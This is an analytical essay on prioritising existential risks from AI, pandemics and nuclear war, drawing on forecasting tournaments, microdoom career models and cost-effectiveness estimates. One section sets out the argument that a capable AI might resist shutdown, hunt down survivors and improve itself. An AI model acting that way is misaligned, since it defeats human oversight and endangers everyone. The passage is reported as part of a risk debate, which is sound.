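Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. AI progress surprised both superforecasters and experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

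These results do not show that the experts are also right about extinction. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the real figure was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero.

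The bad forecasts about AI progress are relevant to one part of the argument, how soon very capable AI will arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. For AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. Even with this assumption, the superforecasters' median was half of what the experts had given without it, so the two groups mostly disagree about what such systems would do.

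FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, which gave it another way to compare them. The top 20% of superforecasters at this task had a median forecast of 0.088% for extinction from AI, and the top 20% of AI experts, just five people, had 0.24%. Hadshar cautions against reading too much into this. Superforecasters beat the experts at the task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

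### Whether each catastrophe could kill everyone

People who rank AI first can point out that a sufficiently capable system, unlike nuclear fallout, would respond to what its victims did. If it wanted to prevent humans from shutting it down, it might look for survivors, and it could combine several weapons or invent new ones. In the tournament, forecasters who expected higher risk argued that such a system might improve itself and would only need to succeed once. Prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think intelligent machines could endanger civilization. AI may also increase the danger from pandemics and nuclear war, and some members of the 2026 panel argued that it is becoming hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI plays no part.

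Other specialists disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, as someone who puts the probability below 0.01%. Sceptics in the tournament said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down the millions who live in remote places. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, cites a 2025 report in which the research organization RAND similarly concluded that even a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors. These are good objections to a forecast of extinction, but they are much weaker against a forecast of permanent disempowerment, since people in remote places could survive and still have no say in what happens next.

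The argument about pathogens starts from the falling cost of making them. Most teams in the tournament expected technology to put dangerous pathogens within reach of more people, and several forecasters thought that creating them would be easier than defending against them. A group that wants to kill everyone also wouldn't need to control whom a pathogen infects. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about a particularly bad case, mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary organisms, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize them. The scientists recommended that nobody create them.

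Many forecasters in the tournament doubted that states or terrorists would want biological weapons, because a pathogen is expensive to develop and may kill the attacker's own side, while bombs and poisons are easier to aim. The forecasters also disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that spreads well and kills most of the people it infects. The doubts about motive apply mainly to governments, and don't cover an accident or an attacker who wants everyone dead.

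The case for prioritizing nuclear war is that the weapons already exist and have nearly been used several times. Superforecasters considered nuclear war the most likely of the three to kill a tenth of humanity. There are also specific measures to work on. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a presentation of the 2024 survey, describes "failsafe reviews", in which nuclear-armed states would look for and fix problems that could cause an accidental launch. Experts estimated that the reviews would cut the risk of ten million deaths by 20%, while superforecasters estimated 10%.

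Extinction from a nuclear war would probably require a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that some forecasters expected a catastrophic winter after a war between India and Pakistan alone, while others doubted that even a global war would cause one, and nobody can test the models of such a winter. The sceptics added that a war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra are unlikely targets. The 13 nuclear experts thought extinction about 15 times less likely than a catastrophe, so they seem to have shared much of this doubt.

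### How many people already work on each

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on other work, according to a count that Hazem cites. The total was about 400 in 2022. The count leaves out researchers who do safety work only part-time, and it is probably already too low, since fellowship programmes expected to train another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026.

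The number of people working on pandemics or nuclear war depends on whom you include. Governments pay large numbers of people to work on vaccines, disease surveillance and arms control, and most of them never think about extinction. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem directly. It then lowers the solvability score if others are making progress indirectly, since they will already have tried many of the promising approaches. This is consistent, but it moves much of the uncertainty from the number of people, which could be measured, to the solvability score, which has to be guessed.

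When the MacArthur Foundation, once among the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, left the field, nuclear war became more neglected by definition. A donor might see this as a reason to step in, but if the foundation left because its grants were achieving little, the solvability score should fall too, and the next dollar may do no more good than before.

FRI also asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of each. FRI then asked them to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were already spending anything on catastrophic risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share and AI the second largest. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was underfunded at the margin.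 Neglectedness is supposed to capture this distinction, which may explain why they gave AI the largest share of the new researchers' time despite putting the risk from it at 0.38%.

### A ranking, and what it takes to change it

Suppose that 1,100 people work on each risk, and that doubling their number would remove 5% of it. The 5% is Hazem's assumption for AI. It comes from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and he says that nobody has measured it. (He later found errors in other numbers in his post, and endorses it only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.) For AI, using the superforecasters' 0.38%, or 3,800 microdooms, one more person removes

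$$\frac{3{,}800 \times 0.05}{1{,}100} \approx 0.17 \text{ microdooms}$$

The same calculation with the other extinction estimates, and with Ord's figures, gives:

| Microdooms removed by one more person | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.17 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.005 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

AI ranks first in every column if doubling the effort on AI safety removes 5% of the risk, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish 5% from 1%. If AI safety is one of the problems where progress is slow, and doubling the effort removes only 1%, the numbers for AI fall to 0.03, 0.27 and 0.9, with everything else unchanged. Pathogens then rank first on the experts' estimates and on Ord's, and AI and nuclear weapons are nearly tied on the superforecasters'.

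Changing the number of workers has a similar effect. If about 2,200 new fellows all stayed in AI safety, the field would have 3,300 people. By the experts' estimates, one more person would then remove 0.45 microdooms, the same as one more person working on pathogens. This is not a forecast, because many of the fellows will leave and the pathogen figure assumes a workforce of 1,100 that nobody has counted. But a ranking from 2022 could be out of date even if nobody has changed their mind about the risks.

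The estimated 10% to 20% effect of failsafe reviews does not by itself justify a higher solvability figure for nuclear war, because it assumes that governments have adopted the reviews. Converting it into the effect of doubling the number of people working on the problem requires knowing how likely the newcomers are to persuade those governments. The estimate is also for a war that kills ten million people, and the effect on the risk of extinction could be different. If 10% were still the right figure, nuclear weapons would rise to 0.07 microdooms on the superforecasters' estimates, which is more than AI at a solvability of 1% but not at 5%.

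The ranking can also change, without any change in assumptions about solvability, if a donor wants to prevent catastrophes whether or not they end in extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. If the same number of people worked on each problem and both were equally solvable, nuclear weapons would rank first on the superforecasters' estimates, but AI would still rank first on the experts'.

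In the table, AI leads the second-ranked risk by a factor of three to five, or about one to one and a half points on 80,000 Hours' scale. 80,000 Hours' own rule treats a gap of that size as a close call. The only gap that reaches four points is between AI and nuclear war on Ord's figures, where it is hundredfold. On the superforecasters' estimates, the same gap is about fivefold.

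## Estimates of what one more researcher or dollar achieves

The ranking of AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons divided the effect of doubling a workforce equally among the newcomers. The first newcomer would probably achieve more than the last, because people usually take up the most promising work first. Because of these diminishing returns, a field's current size matters to anyone thinking of joining it. Several people have tried to estimate how much returns diminish.

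### Three models of an AI safety career

In 2023, a forum writer modelled how many microdooms one more AI safety professional averts. The writer called the models extremely naive and assumed that the existential risk from AI is above 20%. In the most detailed one, the risk removed grows with the logarithm of the number of people:

$$R(n) = A \times \frac{\ln n}{\ln N}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in the field, *N* is an "ideal" number, and *A* is the risk that the ideal number would remove, in percentage points. With *A* = 20%, *n* = 350 and *N* = 100,000, one more person removes

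$$R(n+1) - R(n) \approx \frac{A}{n \ln N} = \frac{0.2}{350 \times 11.5} \approx 0.00005$$

The result is just under 50 microdooms (the writer gives 49). With the 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025, it falls to about 16. Raising the ideal number a hundredfold, to ten million, only lowers the 49 to about 35. But the result is proportional to *A*, which is a guess.

In the linear model, the writer assumes that increasing the number of people from 350 to 10,000 would remove ten percentage points of risk, with every newcomer contributing equally. In the Pareto model, named after a distribution in which a few cases make up most of the total, the writer assumes that the existing 350 people together remove ten points and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good.

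| Model | Microdooms per person, field of 350 | Field of 1,100, other assumptions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | 49 | 16 |
| Pareto | median 31, mean 286 | median 10, mean 91 |

The estimates of 49 and 286 microdooms come from almost the same belief about the field. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people reduce the risk by 10.2 percentage points, or about 290 microdooms each, and the next person reduces it by 49, about a sixth of that average. The Pareto model's mean of 286 describes people already in the field, not what a newcomer would add, so it is the wrong number for somebody choosing a career.

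A logarithm is convenient, but it gives strange results for a very small field. Each doubling removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, whether the field grows from 50,000 people to 100,000 or from one to two. The curve implies that the first person ever to work on AI safety would have achieved nothing and the second would have averted 12,000 microdooms.

The writer concluded that, on every model, one more professional averts at least one microdoom, which is worth 8,000 present lives. This is true only if the risk is large. If the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, and 100,000 people would remove all of it, the logarithmic model gives 0.3 microdooms per career in a field of 1,100 people. That is still about 2,400 lives, which would cost nearly $10 million to save with bednets.

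### One wrong input

Hazem was a first-year university student in April 2026, choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to give the profits away. He wanted a deliberately low estimate that would persuade sceptical friends. His main inputs were:

- the probability of an AI catastrophe: 0.75%
- the share of that risk removed by each doubling of cumulative research: 5%
- his own output before very capable AI arrives in about 2033: 1.7 researcher-years, out of 15,000 for the whole field
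- the share of his work that nobody else would have done: 30%
- the number of people at stake, including future generations: 90 billion
- the cost of saving a life through a health charity: $4,000

The figure of 1.7 researcher-years is based on only 3.6 years of work after graduation, at the lower output typical of junior academics. The figure of 90 billion is based on two assumptions, a 2% chance per generation that something else ends humanity and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent.

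He put the value of his career at $13.6 million in donations to health charities. He then raised the price of a life from $4,000 to about $5,400, because AI might soon end poverty without his help, or kill the people his donations had saved. To match his research he would have to give about $5.1 million a year. (The inputs above multiply out to only about half of the $13.6 million, so his calculator seems to contain a step that he didn't describe.)

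At $4,000 per life, $13.6 million represents 3,400 lives. Out of 90 billion lives, that is about 0.04 microdooms, roughly 1/400 of the logarithmic model's estimate for a field of 1,100. The largest part of the gap comes from the effect of doubling effort, which is 1.2 percentage points in the 2023 model and 0.04 in Hazem's.

In May, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety told Hazem that its forecast was 25%, not the 0.75% he had attributed to it. Even the group's most optimistic member had given a figure above 0.75%. Hazem couldn't work out where the number had come from. He had used an AI model to find sources and probably hadn't checked this one. The date of 2033 came from a forecast that he had dated to January 2026, but it was three years older.

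His result is proportional to the probability of catastrophe. A probability of 25% gives about $170 million a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about $2.5 million, a 66-fold difference. Both probabilities come from people with good forecasting records.

The mistake made his estimate too low, so it doesn't undermine his claim that such a career has high value even on sceptical assumptions. But it does show how hard it is to detect a wrong input from the result of such a calculation. Readers praised the analysis for nearly six weeks, and $5.1 million looked no less plausible than $170 million would have. Hazem warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. His statement that the result falls to $1 million if a doubling removes 3% of the risk instead of 5% may be one of them. A proportional fall would leave $3.1 million, or $1.5 million if he had also switched to the superforecasters'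 probability.

### Biosecurity

Thorstad's corrections to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate concerned the value of the future. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) focuses more on the probability of extinction, which it estimates by three separate methods because there is no historical record to calculate it from.

One method uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that an engineered one would.

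Another estimate, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, starts with the risk of accidents in American research on dangerous pathogens. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance that such an accident starts a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to cover deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to cover other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

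The last method extrapolates from past attacks. In data on chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If this pattern holds at every scale, about one attack in 70,000 kills more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks that large lead to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.5 in a million. But in the list of 42 bioterrorism incidents that the paper uses, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people, so reaching five billion deaths means extending the pattern by a factor of a billion.

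The estimated cost per year of life saved is the cost divided by the product of the expected number of extinctions in a century, the years of life lost in each (10¹⁶) and the fraction of the risk removed.

| Method | Risk of extinction per century | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

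Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that health systems meeting international standards everywhere would cost $250 billion over a century. The World Bank thought that such systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie lowered this figure to 1% for extinction, because an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would design a pathogen to get past medical defences. That is a sensible reason to use a lower number, but no data support 1% over 0.1% or 5%.

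They concluded that reducing the risk of extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as reducing the risk of smaller attacks. Their comparison counts the full $250 billion as the cost of reducing the risk from each size of attack, although the same clinics and laboratories would protect against all of them, and against natural pandemics. It therefore shows where most of the expected benefit lies, rather than comparing two projects that a government has to choose between.

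Most of the benefit comes from the very long future. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future years at 5%, their survey method gave $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life, which is still below the $100,000 limit usually applied to health spending in rich countries. The other two methods gave $190,000 to $16 million, which is above it. These results imply that the spending passes this test if the risk of extinction is above roughly 0.03% per century. It would therefore pass at the 1% estimated by biorisk experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but not at the superforecasters' 0.01%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the other two methods conservative, because neither allows for technology that makes weapons easier to build. They also recommended more research before anybody commits large sums.

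### Food after a nuclear war

In a nuclear winter, most survivors of the war could starve. Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared preparing such foods with AI safety research. They gave each input a range, drew 32,000 random combinations, and calculated how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar spent on each preserves.

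They did this twice. Some of the inputs in one version came from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, while Anders Sandberg, one of the authors, supplied the inputs for the other. The means for a full-scale war between the US and Russia were:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost | 42% | 7% |
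| Share of that loss which the preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the means gives a rough estimate of the result. In the survey version, multiplying a 12% chance of war over 20 years by 42% and then by 30% gives about 1.5% of humanity's potential preserved for $80 million. Sandberg's version gives about 0.5% for $40 million. He thought the war would do a sixth as much lasting damage but the preparation would stay useful for nearly four times as long, so the results per dollar are similar.

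The estimate for AI assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. It also assumes that each recruit costs $6 million over a career and eventually leads to 2.3 recruits in total, counting the original one. If the AI risk is about 5%, each recruit averts roughly ten microdooms.

In the survey version, the average dollar of the full resilient foods budget did 20 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, and in Sandberg's version it did 10 times as much. For the next dollar, the ratios were 400 and 100, respectively. The simulations gave a 98% to 99% probability that the next dollar does more good if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety, and an 84% to 93% probability for the hundred-millionth dollar.

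Some of the inputs look very generous. The survey version uses a 12% chance of full-scale war within 20 years, which is higher than the tournament's forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (8% from experts, 4% from superforecasters). Only eight of the 32 people who received the survey answered it. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biased the answers in favour of their conclusion. For smaller disasters that cut food production by about 10%, the respondents expected a loss of 13% of humanity's potential, while Sandberg expected 0.03%.

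The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, chose *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for its first evaluation. Its page for the paper shows that the three evaluators gave overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The 40 came from Alex Bates, whom *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* introduces as an award-winning cost-effectiveness analyst. In *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, it seemed "prima facie absurd" to Bates (2023) that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The budget appeared to include nothing for raw materials or for spreading the knowledge, and the model assumed that distribution networks would survive. In their reply, the authors agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate.

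Bates also objected to the assumption of logarithmic returns, which nobody had tested. The assumption matters a lot here because less than $1 million had gone directly into resilient foods, so a logarithmic curve makes the next dollar far more valuable than the hundred-millionth (about 67 times in the survey version). Bates argued that if the money pays for inventing a food, the early dollars achieve nothing until the invention is complete. The authors replied that early research and planning are cheap and raise the chance of success. They had also suggested that just telling national leaders about these foods could save many lives. These are good reasons to try the cheap measures first, but they don't show whether returns are logarithmic.

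In the paper's sensitivity test, reversing the conclusion required setting three inputs to their pessimistic ends in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. The test varied only the inputs for food, and not the effect of doubling AI safety work, which the paper had given a range from 0.1% to 10%.

A claim about the next dollar differs from a claim about the whole budget. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared preparing for disasters that disable industry with work on AI safety. They put the chance that spending about $40 million on preparations is more cost-effective than AI safety at 50% to 88%, but still thought that AI safety deserved more money in total.

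### What a basis point costs and what it is worth

An estimate in dollars per basis point lets a funder compare projects that address different risks. The forecaster NunoSempere (2026) collected such figures and added his own in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. He had written it a few years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive.

| Source | Dollars per basis point | What the number describes |
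|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | $1.6 million to $4 million | the cost of a hypothetical project |
| NunoSempere, floor | $5.4 million | what funders can afford if their money has to remove all the risk |
| NunoSempere, AI safety benchmark | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | the cost of technical AI safety research |
| Linch Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | a gut feeling about the available grants |
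| NunoSempere, ceiling | $3 billion | the most that humanity could usefully spend |
| Khorton, a forum user | $3.5 billion | the value of the present lives saved |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | the bar for beating global development work |
| NunoSempere, earlier answer | over $70 billion | the value of the present lives saved |

The figures for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, seem to contain an error. Its example reduces risk by 0.6 percentage points (60 basis points) for $8 billion to $20 billion, or $133 million to $333 million per basis point, so the cheapest entry in the table should be close to Zhang's.

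Much of the remaining spread comes from people answering different questions. Khorton's $3.5 billion is the most one could pay to reduce existential risk by a basis point and still do as well as health charities, not an estimate of what that reduction would cost. The earlier $32 million per microdoom is also a break-even price, but Khorton's uses a cost of about $4,400 per life saved. NunoSempere compares the difference to headphones that were worth at least $6,000 to him, when excellent ones cost less than $500. He thinks confusing worth with cost has led people to overvalue longtermist projects.

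A donor choosing between bednets and existential risk needs to compare the cost of reducing the risk by a basis point with what that reduction is worth, while a donor who has already chosen existential risk needs to know the lowest cost available. Paying $500 million for a basis point would be a bargain compared with bednets, but a waste if another project could achieve the same reduction for $30 million. Likewise, Hazem's $5.1 million a year is what his research is worth at health-charity prices. As a commenter told him, a donor could probably get the same effect by funding AI safety for far less than $1 million a year.

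NunoSempere estimated lower and upper bounds on how much a funder should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). For the lower bound, he divided all the money available for existential risk, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, by a total risk of 7% to 30%. A funder who finds a basis point for less should pay enthusiastically. For the upper bound, he imagined a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. He considers anything that costs more per basis point grossly inefficient or a case of Pascal's mugging.

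The pandemic and food estimates both fall outside these limits. The $250 billion for health systems works out at $125 billion per basis point on the most favourable survey answer, and at $18 trillion or more on the other two methods. All these figures are far above the ceiling, though most of them looked cheap per year of life because the paper counted 10¹⁶ years. Resilient foods cost about $500,000 per basis point, a tenth of the floor. In their reply to the evaluation, the authors gave a figure equivalent to $2 million, but they had converted their result incorrectly. Either figure would make resilient foods an extraordinary opportunity, if the inputs that Bates and others doubted are right.

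Some of the figures also depend on others. Thomas Kwa priced a wide range of other projects in an unpublished document by working backwards from Zhang's gut feeling, so agreement between his prices and Zhang's is not independent evidence for either.

### The effect of doubling the effort

All the AI safety estimates depend on how far the risk falls when the effort doubles, which nobody has measured. Hazem's calculator uses 5% by default, a number that comes from a comment written four years earlier to illustrate a method. The comment replied to a 2022 forum post on the value of AI safety careers, which took the chance that the whole field averts a disaster and divided it by the number of people. The commenter objected that this gives an average, and that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. The commenter proposed thinking in doublings instead, and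 added that the results might be similar but a bit smaller "if we thought" each doubling removed 5% to 10% of the remaining risk.

The resilient foods paper takes its 3% from an earlier, unpublished model, which it describes as the only credible one publicly available. The range of 0.1% to 10% accurately reflects how little anybody knows.

Even the assumption that each doubling has the same effect could be wrong. Another commenter in 2022 pointed out that a brilliant researcher might be unable to make AI safe alone but could succeed with an organization. In that case, returns would increase for a while as the field grew, and adding one more person could achieve more than the average per person.

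NunoSempere tried to avoid the problem by estimating what the whole AI safety community has achieved, because he finds one person's chance of averting a catastrophe too small to imagine. He put the community's total effect at 0.01% to 2%, reasoning that it was not completely insignificant but definitely below 5%, and that 2% was a reasonable upper limit. He combined this with a community of 300 to 10,000 people, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, to get the AI safety benchmark in the table. SoGive's editor thought the effect could be higher, and the Pareto model of 2023 had assumed 10%. The benchmark's median is $27 million per basis point, but its mean is $94 billion, because a few simulated cases in which the community achieved almost nothing dominate the mean.

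Another forum writer, estimating the value of an hour of AI safety work, gave the whole field a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% in a low estimate, and a 50% chance of cutting it by 5% in a middle one. A year of work saves about 40 years of life in the low estimate and a million in the middle one. The guesses about the field's effect differ by a factor of 250, and different assumptions about the size of the field, the length of the work and the years of life at stake account for the remaining factor of 100.

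NunoSempere recommends counting intermediate results, such as research papers, insights or contacts with policymakers, instead of directly estimating the risk removed. Some of these could be tested fairly. For example, a fellowship could compare how much useful research was later done by applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. That would show whether the fellowship produces researchers. But to compare it with a project that produces new laws, a funder would still have to judge how much risk a researcher removes.

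## Whether some people and projects do far more than others

Most estimates of what one more researcher or dollar achieves describe an average or typical case. A funder choosing between applicants also needs to know how much applicants differ in what they achieve, and how much of that difference anyone could have predicted.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few cases account for most of the total. Suppose 100 projects save 1,000 lives between them. One saves 550, nine save 40 each, and the other 90 save one each. The average project saves ten lives but the median project saves one, so the best project is 55 times as good as the average and 550 times as good as the median. If every project had saved between five and 15 lives, with the same total, the best would be at most 1.5 times as good as the average.

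The figure of 550 is known only ex post, after the results are in. If nobody can tell the projects apart ex ante, before they start, each is expected to save ten lives and choosing carefully gains nothing. If a donor can identify the best ten but can't tell which of them will save 550 people, each of the ten is expected to save 91. Projects can therefore differ greatly ex post but only slightly, or not at all, ex ante.

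### Differences between projects

In 2013, Toby Ord used a World Bank collection to compare about 100 health measures in poor countries by the years of healthy life each saves per dollar. The best measures were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and about 50 times as cost-effective as the median. The comparison with the worst means little, because some measures achieve almost nothing and dividing by a number close to zero can give a ratio of any size.

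80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) looks for the same pattern in other collections. The table compares the average of the best 2.5% in each collection with the median and mean of the whole collection.

| Collection | Best 2.5% compared with the median | Compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health, poor countries | 52 times | 11 times |
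| Public health, UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social policies with positive effects | 68 times | 16 times |
| Schooling, poor and middle-income countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Cutting greenhouse gases | 18 times | 8 times |
| Schooling, UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

The mean is the fairer comparison for somebody who hasn't chosen a project yet, because it is what they would get on average by picking at random. The last row may show a smaller spread because most of its figures combine several studies, which removes some of the random error. If so, part of the spread in the other rows is random error.

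The history of bednets suggests that this part can be large. In the World Bank collection, $1,000 spent on bednets was estimated to save 90 years of healthy life. GiveWell's 2022 estimate was equivalent to about six years, a fifteenth as many. 80,000 Hours attributes most of the fall to errors in the original estimate and some to donors having used up the best opportunities. Bednets still rank among the best health measures. Other highly ranked measures, such as vaccinating children, are hard for a new donor to fund because the Gates Foundation and aid agencies already pay for nearly all of them.

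Allowing for these problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable projects in a field are really three to ten times as good as the mean, and probably nearer three. Including projects that are hard to measure might widen the gap by another factor of two to ten, but this is an impression based on other people's estimates. In a survey it cites, the median expert in global health thought the best charity was about 100 times as cost-effective as the average one. The experts may have been thinking of results in hindsight, or comparing the best charity with the median instead of the average.

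Differences between fields can be larger. The average health measure in poor countries saved more years of healthy life for the same money than the best 2.5% of public health measures in the UK, and about 25 times as many as the average UK measure. 80,000 Hours thinks problem areas often differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, which is much more than this comparison shows.

### Differences between people

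Some people also achieve far more than others in the same job. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, reviewed research on how much. At the extreme, the top 1% of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator account for more than 80% of the founders' equity. Other results are much less dramatic:

| Measure | Share of the total held by the top 1% | 99th percentile compared with the median |
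|---|---|---|
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% | 26 times |
| Citations over a scientific career | 7.2% | 7.5 times |
| Papers over a scientific career | 4.0% | 3.8 times |
| Output in jobs such as cook | 3.7% | 1.7 times |
| Output in jobs such as mail carrier | 3.0% | 1.4 times |

The top 1% have nearly the same share in the distributions of scientific papers and cooks' output, although statisticians would call the first heavy-tailed and the second thin-tailed. Daniel and Todd therefore recommend asking how heavy a tail is instead of whether it is heavy. They also warn against comparing groups that were selected to different degrees. Authors on the bestseller list, for example, are already a tiny minority of authors.

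All of these figures describe results after the fact. The best evidence on prediction comes from a 2016 study of 2,887 physicists with long careers. It models each paper's citations as the product of a constant ability for each scientist and luck that varies from paper to paper. Luck matters more than ability for a single paper but mostly averages out over a career. A scientist at the 99th percentile of ability can expect 2.9 times as many citations *per paper* as the median scientist. Total citations differ more because scientists also vary in how many papers they write and some luck remains.

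An employer can't observe the ability factor directly and has to estimate it from earlier papers, but the early record predicts later success reasonably well. In mathematics, each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5% more citations later. A gap of 20 points, nearly half the maximum score, would predict about 2.4 times as many citations. These differences are useful, but far smaller than those among startups.

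Readers of Daniel and Todd's review pointed out that differences in success can exaggerate differences in the quality of the work. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, so a slightly better book can sell many times as many copies. Researchers similarly tend to cite the same paper even if the next best is nearly as good. One reader asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times more for the best researcher because that person's work gets 1,000 more citations. The funder should not if the second-best researcher would have found almost the same thing.

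Another reader cited more encouraging evidence about prediction, from a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Many inventors go ahead despite a bad rating, so the ratings can be compared with results. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. This is evidence that experts can recognize a hopeless invention, but not that they can tell a good one from one that is 100 times better.

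Daniel and Todd still guess that predictable differences are often large in complex work whose results can spread widely, though the review made them slightly less confident. Todd writes in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) that the differences can be really important but are often oversold.

### What replaces measurement in work on existential risk

Each of these studies counts something that has happened, such as an illness avoided or a paper cited, but nobody can count averted extinctions. A citation count also can't show whether a paper on AI safety or pandemics reduced the risk, and a much-cited paper could have increased it. The collections of projects mostly leave out research and lobbying, which make up much of the work on existential risk.

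In a forum discussion, *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*, Todd agreed that this omission makes the spread in the data smaller than the true spread. A theoretical reason to expect a heavy tail is that a project's effect is the product of several factors, so a project that does well on all of them will be far better than one that does moderately well on each. But as Todd noted, every extra factor is also another way for the project to achieve nothing, so a long list of advantages can make a project look better than it is.

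Estimates for AI safety have sometimes simply assumed that a few people do most of the good. The Pareto model of microdooms, for example, had a tenth of the people doing 90% of it. In Daniel and Todd's data, the top tenth of scientists receive 34% of career citations. The only group for which they report a top-tenth share of 90% or more is wealth holders in England and Wales in 1910. Work on existential risk could be that unequal, but the data on science and ordinary jobs don't suggest it is.

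A funder can also ask informed people to compare projects. If a researcher says that grant A is worth ten of grant B, and that B is worth five of grant C, then A should be worth 50 of C. Asking the researcher to compare A with C separately tests whether their answers are consistent, and asking several researchers shows how much they disagree. NunoSempere thinks this is feasible but gives it only a "maybe", because it takes a lot of time and the reasons behind the numbers stay hidden. He prefers it to scoring projects on a checklist, where a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

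He suggests that the work of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, could be worth 0.1 in one year and 10 in another, in arbitrary units, depending on whether its bets succeed. That is a hundredfold difference between two years of the same fund, and it is mostly visible only afterwards.

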